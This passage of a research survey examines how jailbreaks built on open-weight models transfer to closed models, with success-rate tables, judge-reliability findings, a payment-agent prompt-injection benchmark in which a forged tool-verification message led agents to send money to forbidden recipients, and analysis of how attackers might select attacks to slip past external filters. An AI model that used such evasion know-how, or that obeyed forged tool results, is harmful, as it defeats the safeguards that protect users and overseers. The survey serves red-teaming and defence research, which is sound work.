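The evidence that hardening has this effect is thin. It is strongest for lightly hardened image classifiers, but heavy hardening made non-targeted attacks on image classifiers transfer less well. The competition's figures could come largely from selection, though selection alone would still make a robust open model useful for screening attacks before use. In *ContextualJailbreak*, however, attacks from the hardest model transferred worst to the two unrelated models. The trade-off is most plausible when a developer gives the same safety training to an open model and a closed one with closely related weights,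 because an attack that still works on one after the training may exploit a gap that the training left in both.

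## How attacks from open models fare against closed systems

In studies from 2023 to late 2026, most old attacks no longer work well on newer closed models, but some newer attacks, also made on open models, still succeed a third of the time or more. The studies test such different things that success rates for GPT-5 alone range from 0% to 70%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than the headline figures, which can't establish a trend.

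### Old attacks on new models

Vicuna, the surrogate used in 2023, has the longest test record. In *TAO-Attack*'s tests, attacks found on Vicuna with Zou and colleagues' original search succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 2023 result. None succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo, although the method had worked about a third of the time on the original GPT-4. Attacks from the improved search succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% to 6% on two Gemini models.

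*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* compares two more recent OpenAI models.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 16.33% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 4.33% | 0% |
| Suffixes made on open models | 31.33% | 0% |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the prompt | 41.00% | 0% |
| TAP: a branching version of PAIR | 43.33% | 0% |
| The paper's attack, basic version | 44.33% | 1.67% |
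| The paper's attack, strongest version | 46.67% | 18.67% |

Only some of these attacks rely on an open surrogate. PAIR and TAP normally refine their prompts by querying the target itself, and they failed on GPT-5 as completely as the transferred suffixes did. GPT-5 therefore seems to resist attacks better in general. If it had only become less similar to open models, direct attacks should still have worked.

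Hand-written jailbreaks did worse on GPT-4.1 than making the same request without a jailbreak. A plausible reason is that these jailbreaks had been public for years, so OpenAI could train its models or filters to recognise them. An attack can stop working because it is well known, even if the weakness it exploits remains.

The strongest version of the new attack runs its search on a more permissive stand-in model, and the paper gives Vicuna as an example. If the researchers used Vicuna against GPT-5, then a 2023 model still produced working attacks on a much newer closed model once the search improved. The 18.67% is slightly inflated because it is the best of four settings tested on GPT-5. Two of the others reached about 16%, and the fourth reached 1.67%.

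In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. They prepared the prompts on Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini, depending on the method, and scored every answer with the same automatic judge. The jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within a model family. Some small models resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks.

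Using one judge throughout makes this better evidence of decline than comparing separate papers would. It still covers only known methods, most of which didn't need an open surrogate. An attacker who wrote new prompts for each new model might see a smaller decline.

Newer models can also be easier to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same two families of attack on three Claude models and counted a success only if four of five judges agreed. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8, and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The study attacked the models directly, so it measured robustness rather than transfer. But if a new release can be easier to break directly, the success rate of transferred attacks need not fall steadily from one release to the next.

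### New attacks on new models

*JailBound*, from November 2026, is the broadest recent evidence that attacks still transfer. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to write jailbreak prompts, refined them by searching on another copy of that model, and sent the refined prompts to 45 other models. The table shows the success rates on the closed models.

| Developer | Success on each model |
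|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 36.3%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, GPT-5.1 32.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 47.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 24.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 17.5% |

Attack success on OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The three Claude models belong to one generation, so their results can't show a change over time. *JailBound* gives no error bars, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

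These rates are averages over two versions of the search. One version looked for the strongest attacks on the surrogate, and the other favoured prompts where small changes had a large effect on the surrogate's tendency to comply. The first usually did better when the researchers ran it directly on an open model, but the second transferred better to every target. This fits the earlier evidence that a search can overfit to its surrogate.

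The searches refined prompts that were already jailbreaks, so the success rates alone don't show how much the surrogate contributed. On 11 open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the starting prompts succeeded between 16% and 40% of the time. The transferred prompts succeeded 18 to 28 percentage points more often on each of these models, which suggests that the search helped considerably. *JailBound* reports no starting rate for the closed models, so some of the 32.9% success rate on GPT-5.1 could come from prompts that would have worked without any search on an open model.

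### Five results for GPT-5 and its successor

The table puts the conflicting results side by side. Each attack uses at least one open model.

| Study | Target | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-5 | Older suffixes | 0% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-5 | New attack, strongest version | 18.67% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-5 | Image made on a small Qwen model | 26% |
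| *JailBound* | GPT-5.1 | Text refined on a Qwen model | 32.9% |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | GPT-5 | Simulated conversations developed on gpt-oss | 70% |

Different success rates without an attack explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-5's answers to 24% of the requests were counted as harmful even without an attack. Two older image attacks left the rate at 24%, and the new one raised it to 26%. The new attack's image therefore had almost no effect, even though 26% is higher than the 18.67% in the other study, where the request alone never worked.

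GPT-5 thus scored 0% in one study and 24% in the other without any jailbreak. The two studies used different requests and judges, and probably reached GPT-5 through different services. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports that Microsoft's Azure platform often cut off answers after GPT-5 had begun to comply. Its figures therefore apply to the whole closed system, including Azure's cutoffs, and the model alone may be easier to break.

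The choice of judge alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. To test judging methods, Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini had not refused. Human labellers found that about 22% of them fully answered the harmful question. Based on the paper's error rates, the method from the JailbreakRadar benchmark would have counted about 92% as successes, and the method from StrongREJECT about 8%.

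Eight existing methods for judging whether an attack succeeded were right between 29% and 81% of the time. A judge that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time, more often than four of the eight. Huang and colleagues' own judge was right 97% of the time, but it had the advantage of using the same definition of success as the human labels. Some of the other methods were built to detect something else, such as any breach of a company's safety policy.

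How the attacks were selected explains more of the gap. The 70% figure in *ContextualJailbreak* comes from 40 attacks that were among the most harmful on the surrogate, while other studies average over strong and weak attacks.

A slower kind of selection affects the whole literature. Researchers tend to publish a new attack once it beats older ones on current models. Developers can then train against the published method, and the next paper includes it as a weak baseline. At any date, old attacks will seem to almost never work and new ones to work well, even if an attacker's chances with the latest method never change. To detect a real trend, researchers would need to repeat the same test each year with that year's best open models, keeping the search budget, requests and judge fixed. They would also need to attack the closed models directly, to tell a fall in transfer from a general rise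 in robustness.

### When a jailbreak avoids refusal but gets no harmful answer

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) shows how the same set of answers can support opposite conclusions about transfer. Mitra used an automated search to build a varied collection of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026, then replayed each collection on the other three generations.

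The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The November 2026 version also requires the answer to be harmful. The table gives both measures for three of the targets.

| Target | Direct attack, harmful answer | Transferred attack, harmful answer | Transferred attack, no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% |
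| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% |

By the first measure, about half of the jailbreaks seem to transfer to Gemma 1 and Gemma 3. By the second, harmful answers transferred at rates of only 1.4% to 7.9% between any two generations. Most of the other non-refusals were relevant to the request but harmless.

The percentages cover every jailbreak in a collection, including those that failed on the model they were made for. They therefore understate how often successful attacks transfer, but correcting for this makes little difference. Jailbreaks made on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time there and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if every jailbreak that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of those that worked on Gemma 3 would have transferred.

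The search also gave partial credit for relevant answers that weren't harmful, so it may have filled the collections with prompts that do little more than avoid refusal. A search that rewarded only harmful answers might find attacks that transfer better. The harmful labels are also uncertain. When a larger model checked 46 answers that the original judge had labeled harmful, it gave 34 of them the same label.

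Measured success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 2% on cybercrime requests, but only from 80% to 53% on misinformation requests. A test made up mostly of cybercrime requests would therefore make Gemma 4 look much more resistant than a test on misinformation would. The differences between generations are tentative because each model had only three search runs.

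All the targets were open-weight models without external filters, so filters can't explain the low rate of harmful transfer. The models also came from one developer, which might have made transfer easier. The result counts against the idea that an old open model stays useful, at least for this kind of search. It also resembles early results on images, where attacks often made other classifiers give a wrong label but rarely the label the attacker wanted.

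### Attacks on payment agents

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight companies. People had written the attacks during a public competition to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank. The benchmark's main measure is whether money went to a forbidden recipient, which avoids having to judge whether text is harmful. Because people wrote the attacks against a live agent instead of developing them on open surrogates, the study measures how widely attacks work, not how useful open weights are for developing them.

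In the three settings where the rules allowed payments to some recipients but not others, no attack worked on more than five of the 14 models. When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's final message, 10 of 2,809 attacks worked, each on only one model. When the models received the whole conversation, 73 worked.

| Models beaten | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
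| 5 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but success against one model still helped predict success against another. By a rough calculation from the table, an attack that beat one model had about a one in ten chance of beating any other given model, compared with about one in 300 for an attack chosen at random. Switching models would usually stop a particular attack, as Uchibeke notes, but an attacker would do much better with attacks that had already worked on another model.

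Most of that pattern comes from a single trick. Eight competition sessions produced 103 attempts with a forged message that made it look as though the bank's own tool had already verified the recipient. Those attempts account for 111 of the 130 forbidden payments in the full-conversation test. They worked on seven models from five companies, including two OpenAI models, and failed on the other seven. The trick transferred this widely because several models treated false information about what had already happened as true.

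In another setting, the agent had no permission to make payments, but it was instructed to try anyway and told that a guard would stop it. There, 386 of 853 full-conversation attacks led to a payment on at least one model, and 13 did so on 13 models. That wide success reflects the instructions more than the quality of the attacks.

Models can also behave alike without sharing a weakness. In one setting, 63% of the prompts made all 14 models request a payment, but always to the approved recipient, as their instructions allowed. Counting every payment request as a successful attack would have made transfer look almost universal.

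Automatic judges would have distorted this study's results too. Uchibeke checked two of them against the record of what the agents did. One found 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden payments, and the other missed 35.6%.

### Filters outside the model

An attack that gets past a closed model's refusal may still fail, because a separate filter can block the request or the answer. Anthropic calls its filters of this kind *constitutional classifiers*. It starts with a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, then uses a language model to generate examples of both and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model produces it.

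Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers meant mainly to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which work for a whole range of forbidden questions. It reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version was about as robust on machine-generated tests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

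*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

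This is strong evidence against easy universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got answers to only some of the eight questions could still be dangerous. The testers attacked the protected system directly, so the result doesn't measure how often attacks developed on open models succeed. Those attacks face an added difficulty because an attacker can test them against an open model's refusals but has no copy of the closed system's filter.

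The protection also depends on the subject. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly for severe dangers such as biological weapons, while many jailbreak benchmarks include fraud, harassment and misinformation. An attack can therefore succeed often on a broad benchmark but rarely on the subjects the classifiers cover.

External filters also complicate comparisons between models. In the payment study, providers' input filters blocked 582 tests before the prompt reached the model. Of these, 538 were tests of GPT-6 Astra, so part of its apparent resistance came from its provider's filter.

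### How transfer could rise while the system still holds

Suppose, hypothetically, that attacks from open models now beat a closed model's refusal 30% of the time, and that convergence raises this to 50%. Suppose also that an external filter stops 95% of attacks, whether or not they beat the model. The share that gets through both is

share beating the system = share beating the model × share of those that pass the filter

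With the filter in place, the share of attacks that succeed rises by two thirds, from 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% to 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5%, but attacks still rarely work. The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, so an attack that beats the model is no more likely than any other to pass the filter. The table shows the results without that assumption.

| Hypothetical case | Beat the model | Of those, pass the filter | Beat the system |
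|---|---|---|---|
| Before convergence, independent layers | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| After convergence, independent layers | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Every attack that passes the filter also beats the model | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| The attacker selects attacks that tend to pass the filter | 50% | 30% | 15% |

In the third row, the filter still stops 95% of all attacks, so no more than 5% can beat the system. The last row is worse for the defender because the attacker has changed which attacks the filter faces. The attacker could do this by screening candidates on an open-weight filter model and sending only those that pass. That would work only if open and closed filters make similar mistakes.

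An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, 40 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, which would lower that figure, and the operator may suspend the account before any attempt succeeds.

The layers probably share some failures. A prompt that disguises a harmful request as something innocent could mislead both the model and a filter that reads the same text. Probes may be especially vulnerable because they rely on the model's own activations, so a jailbreak that changes how the model represents the request could mislead the probe too. Cunningham and colleagues combine the probes with separate classifiers, which should reduce this risk.

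Some attacks, though, are easier for a filter to catch than for a model to refuse. A suffix may suppress a refusal without disguising the harmful request. A filter that reads the output can also look for the harmful content, which the answer must contain to be useful to the attacker. The Azure filter apparently caught many attacks on GPT-5 this way. An attacker could ask for an encoded answer, but the model would then have to encode it correctly.

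The payment study is a clearer example of two layers that fail for different reasons. Uchibeke, whose company develops the authorization check in the study, repeated the attacks with that check between the agent and the bank. The check compared each payment with fixed rules, without using the conversation. In the three settings with restricted recipients, the agents alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 tests. With the check in place, they made none in 69,297 tests, and 25,370 of those tests still included a permitted payment. Because many of the attacks came from the same competition sessions, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per session.

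The forged verification message did not affect the check, because the recipient was still not on the approved list. But this protection requires rules that a program can apply without interpreting language. Nobody can list every safe answer to a chemistry question the way a bank can list approved recipients. A filter for such answers has to interpret text, as the model does, so it can make some of the same mistakes.

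## What transfer implies for open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives attackers a model to misuse directly and a surrogate for developing attacks on closed models. The debate over open release is mostly about direct misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions only briefly that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. The emphasis on direct misuse is right for many releases, but not all.

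### Direct misuse and surrogate use

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because a little more training can remove the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

Some recent open models hardly need even that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two of them in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that another open model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for about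 $1,000 each.

An attacker who can do this has less reason to break into a closed model. To compare the two risks, let A be the harm an attacker could do with the best open model before a release, A′ the harm with the best open model afterwards, and C the harm with the strongest closed model. Let p be the chance of getting past the closed system's defences before the release, and p′ the chance afterwards. If an attacker who fails against the closed system falls back on the open model, the release raises the expected harm by

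(1 − p)(A′ − A) + (p′ − p)(C − A′)

The first term comes from direct misuse and the second from surrogate use. The table gives two hypothetical cases in which C is 100 and the release raises the chance of beating the closed system from 10% to 15%.

| Hypothetical release | A | A′ | Added by direct misuse | Added by surrogate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings open models close to the closed frontier | 70 | 90 | 18 | 0.5 |
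| No more capable than existing open models | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the first case, direct misuse adds 36 times as much harm as surrogate use, because the closed model offers little that the new open one doesn't. In the second, all of the added harm comes from surrogate use. Developers usually test a model's dangerous capabilities before release, but in the second case those tests would find nothing new.

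The formula covers only harms that an attacker could cause with either an open-weight or a closed model. It leaves out attacks on the closed system's users, such as an indirect prompt injection that makes someone's AI agent send money to a thief. The thief has to hijack that agent and can't run a private open model instead, so the open model helps only in preparing the attack.

### Irreversibility and the capability gap

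Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined attackers can still find copies. The developer of an open model also can't make anyone install a safer version, while the operator of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once.

The irreversibility of open-weight release is a bigger problem for direct misuse than for surrogate use. A released model keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had. When it is used as a surrogate, however, the developer of the closed target can retrain the target, add filters or withdraw it, which may make the surrogate less useful to the attacker. This protection is weaker if the developer keeps building closed models from the released weights.

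The capability gap between open and closed models determines how much an attacker gains by breaking into a closed one. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones. Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka (2026) have published more precise estimates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score.

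| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

The last figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general capability rose slightly.

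The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much more dangerous the closed models are. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A good surrogate would be most useful to an attacker in the months after such a jump, before any open model catches up.

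### What one more surrogate adds

The effect of a release also depends on what attackers already have. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its *marginal risk*, or how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 work for the idea and calls it central to many risk analyses.

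Attackers can already use any published open model as a surrogate, or attack the closed model using only ordinary queries. Another ordinary surrogate adds very little to these options. Under the logarithmic law for adversarial images, if each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, the 65th surrogate adds about 0.2 points. The law may not hold for jailbreaks, but suffixes made on one open model often fail on unrelated models, so an extra unrelated surrogate may add even less.

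A surrogate closely related to the target could add much more. The clearest case is when a developer releases an open model that shares weights with its closed model, since suffixes have transferred far better between such models than between others. A model distilled from a closed one might also add more, as might an open model that resists attack much better than existing ones, although the evidence that robustness improves a surrogate is mixed.

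Marginal risk is hard to apply because the baseline keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by ten points. The baseline can also fall if old surrogates become less useful as closed models change, so a release that adds little today might be the best surrogate available a year from now.

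A developer can also argue that holding back is pointless because a competitor will soon release a similar model. This may be true for each developer separately, but if they all act on it, none holds back, and the competing releases happen partly because everyone expected them.

### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI used marginal-risk reasoning when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It first checked that the larger model fell short of its "High" capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, in hacking and in AI self-improvement. It then investigated two further questions:

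- **Could attackers fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking?** OpenAI trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to perform better in these fields. Its safety advisory group concluded that even these versions fell short.
- **Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?** OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

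Neither question was about whether attacks developed on gpt-oss would transfer to OpenAI's closed models.

The baseline for the second question can move during a single decision. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a DeepSeek model. Two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without any change to gpt-oss.

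OpenAI's answer to that question also makes the surrogate risk relatively more important. If gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, A′ − A was close to zero, as in the second hypothetical case above, and most of any added risk would come from attacks on more capable closed models. That risk could have been tiny, but neither question measured it.

OpenAI had reasons to examine whether attacks transfer from gpt-oss to its closed models. It trained gpt-oss with reinforcement-learning methods similar to those it used for its closed model o3, and reports that gpt-oss has a similar personality to the models in ChatGPT. It also reused GPT-4o's filters for removing hazardous material from the training data, and used an extended version of a tokenizer from its other models. These similarities don't show that gpt-oss shares weights with a closed model, and the evidence of transfer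 is strongest for models that share weights.

The model card also reports that gpt-oss matched the closed o4-mini at resisting known jailbreaks but did worse when users tried to extract a secret system prompt. On that test, the larger gpt-oss model scored 0.832 and o4-mini scored 0.993, where higher is better. The later transfer tests from gpt-oss to closed models gave no clear sign that the release exposed OpenAI's models in particular.

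A developer of closed models is better placed than anyone else to answer the transfer question before releasing an open one. It could put equal effort into developing attacks on its planned open model and on the best existing open models, then try all the attacks on its closed systems. The difference in success rates would estimate p′ − p while the developer could still change the open model or keep it private.

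### Open models distilled from closed ones

The developer of a closed model can choose not to release the weights of any related model, but a competitor may train a model on the closed model's answers and release its weights.

Closed developers say that competitors are collecting such answers on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ. The campaigns also reached Anthropic's strongest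 models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the only misuse case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights. If the agencies are right, attackers can download a strong model trained partly on a leading closed model's answers. The agencies also list the smaller gpt-oss model among those that Moonshot distilled, so an open model can pass on behavior its developer trained into it without anyone querying a closed model.

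The accusers have commercial or strategic interests in the matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

It is uncertain whether commercial distillation produces good surrogates. Angell and colleagues improved transfer by training students on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and about 2,900 times as many exchanges have been attributed to Alibaba. But the companies mostly sought skills such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and they reportedly drew on models from several developers. The resulting models might therefore resemble many closed models only slightly.

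Anthropic also expects illicitly distilled models to lack the original's safeguards. That would make them more dangerous in themselves but perhaps less useful as surrogates, because an attacker learns little about defeating refusals from a model that rarely refuses. Angell and colleagues made sure that their student models still refused, so their results may not apply to a model whose developer took no such step. To help settle the question, researchers could try attacks developed on Kimi K3 against Claude and compare them with attacks developed on an equally capable open model trained without Claude data.

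### Restriction, testing and open release

People who favour restriction point out that a mistaken release can't be undone. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system that allows release where it is safe and defers it where it isn't. Testing may not be able to determine which releases are safe. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a serious argument for restricting very capable models that could be misused directly. Surrogate risk alone rarely justifies restriction, because most releases add so little to it.

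Others would release models after testing them in the ways an attacker might use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends tests that account for malicious fine-tuning, and says that releasing a model in stages to larger and larger groups is one way to find problems early. It also reports that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

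Filtering the training data does less to prevent an open model from being used as a surrogate. A suffix search like Zou and colleagues' needs only a model that refuses harmful requests and can be made to begin a compliant response. The surrogate doesn't have to contain information about how to make a weapon if the closed target does. A developer could therefore make an open model much safer to release without making it a worse surrogate.

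The case for open release is partly that it helps defenders. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. Much of the research on transfer did too, since outsiders could not otherwise have compared models' activations or refusal directions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

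Openness also has benefits beyond security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Such a small model adds almost nothing to either risk, so a rule that covered every open model would hinder uses like this for little gain in security.

Governments have so far mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing hacking risks covers certain closed models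 but reportedly not open ones.

Zhang describes California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as requiring transparency and documentation, and finds that governments have rarely mandated specific technical measures against the most serious kinds of misuse. A developer required to disclose its safety practices would publish transfer test results only if it had chosen to run such a test.

National rules also have limited reach. The leading open model in December 2026 was Chinese, so an American restriction would not have removed it from attackers' computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

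### Delay, separation and limits on distillation

Delaying an open-weight release gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become freely available. It could also reduce surrogate risk if the company waited to release the open model until it had replaced its most similar closed model. Waiting would help much less if the replacement were built from the old model's weights.

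Delaying a release leaves users and researchers with an older model and weakens the developer's competitive position. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open model was already about three months behind the leading Chinese one. If American developers had waited another three months and nothing else had changed, that gap would have roughly doubled, and attackers could have used the Chinese model in the meantime.

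**Separation** means that a company builds its open and closed models from separate pretraining runs. This should make their specific weaknesses differ more, since models from separate runs fail on less similar sets of jailbreaks. It would do little against the strongest general-purpose jailbreaks, which work on most models.

A separate training run is affordable for a small open model. OpenAI used 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a separate run for an open model as large as those would be far more expensive. Training the open model separately also rules out distilling the closed model into it, which is often the cheapest way to make a small model good.

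A company could go further and give the open model different safety training, but if that training used a weaker method, the open model would be easier to misuse directly. The company could avoid this by keeping its best method and changing only the pretraining run and the safety training examples, although it is not clear how much changing the examples would help.

**Limits on distillation** are already in use. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of queries, checks some customers more strictly and shares information with other companies. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That could make a copy less faithful, and so perhaps a worse surrogate, but a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

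Distillers can adapt by switching to other models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Chinese companies turned to Google's models after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences. ByteDance, by contrast, reportedly chose to bar its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026).

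Someone who only wants a private surrogate is harder to catch than a company training a commercial model. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, an attacker would need about 78 accounts to collect as many answers as Angell and colleagues used.

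## What transfer implies for red-teaming and defence

Attacks that transfer are also useful to defenders. Someone who finds a jailbreak on an open model can test it on closed models and warn their developers if it works, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023. The guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks from small open models that worked on frontier systems.

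Open models matter most to outside *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. These models give them full access to the internals and reduce their legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that probing a closed model for harmful answers violates its developer's usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. A researcher can do most of the work on an open model and send the closed one only a few prompts to confirm the result.

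The developer of a closed model has full access to it and can search it for weaknesses directly, so attacks from open models are mainly an easy source of test prompts and of training examples for filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has argued instead that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines.

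### Benchmarks made from transferred attacks

A fixed list of jailbreaks loses its value as a test once developers have trained their models on it. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that researchers can regenerate. They took 200 harmful requests and ran eight published attack methods on four open development models with seven to nine billion parameters (two Llama, one Gemma and one OLMo). They then tried the large pool of resulting prompts on all four models and kept 500 of the most effective. Researchers can renew the benchmark by rerunning the process with newer models or attacks.

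The table shows how well single-message prompts worked on ten other models. The last column gives the share of model pairs whose success rates differed clearly enough to rank one above the other.

| Source of the prompts | Average success | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, a fixed benchmark | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreaks, a fixed collection of jailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| Best single attack method | 69.9% | 77.8% |
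| Random choice from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
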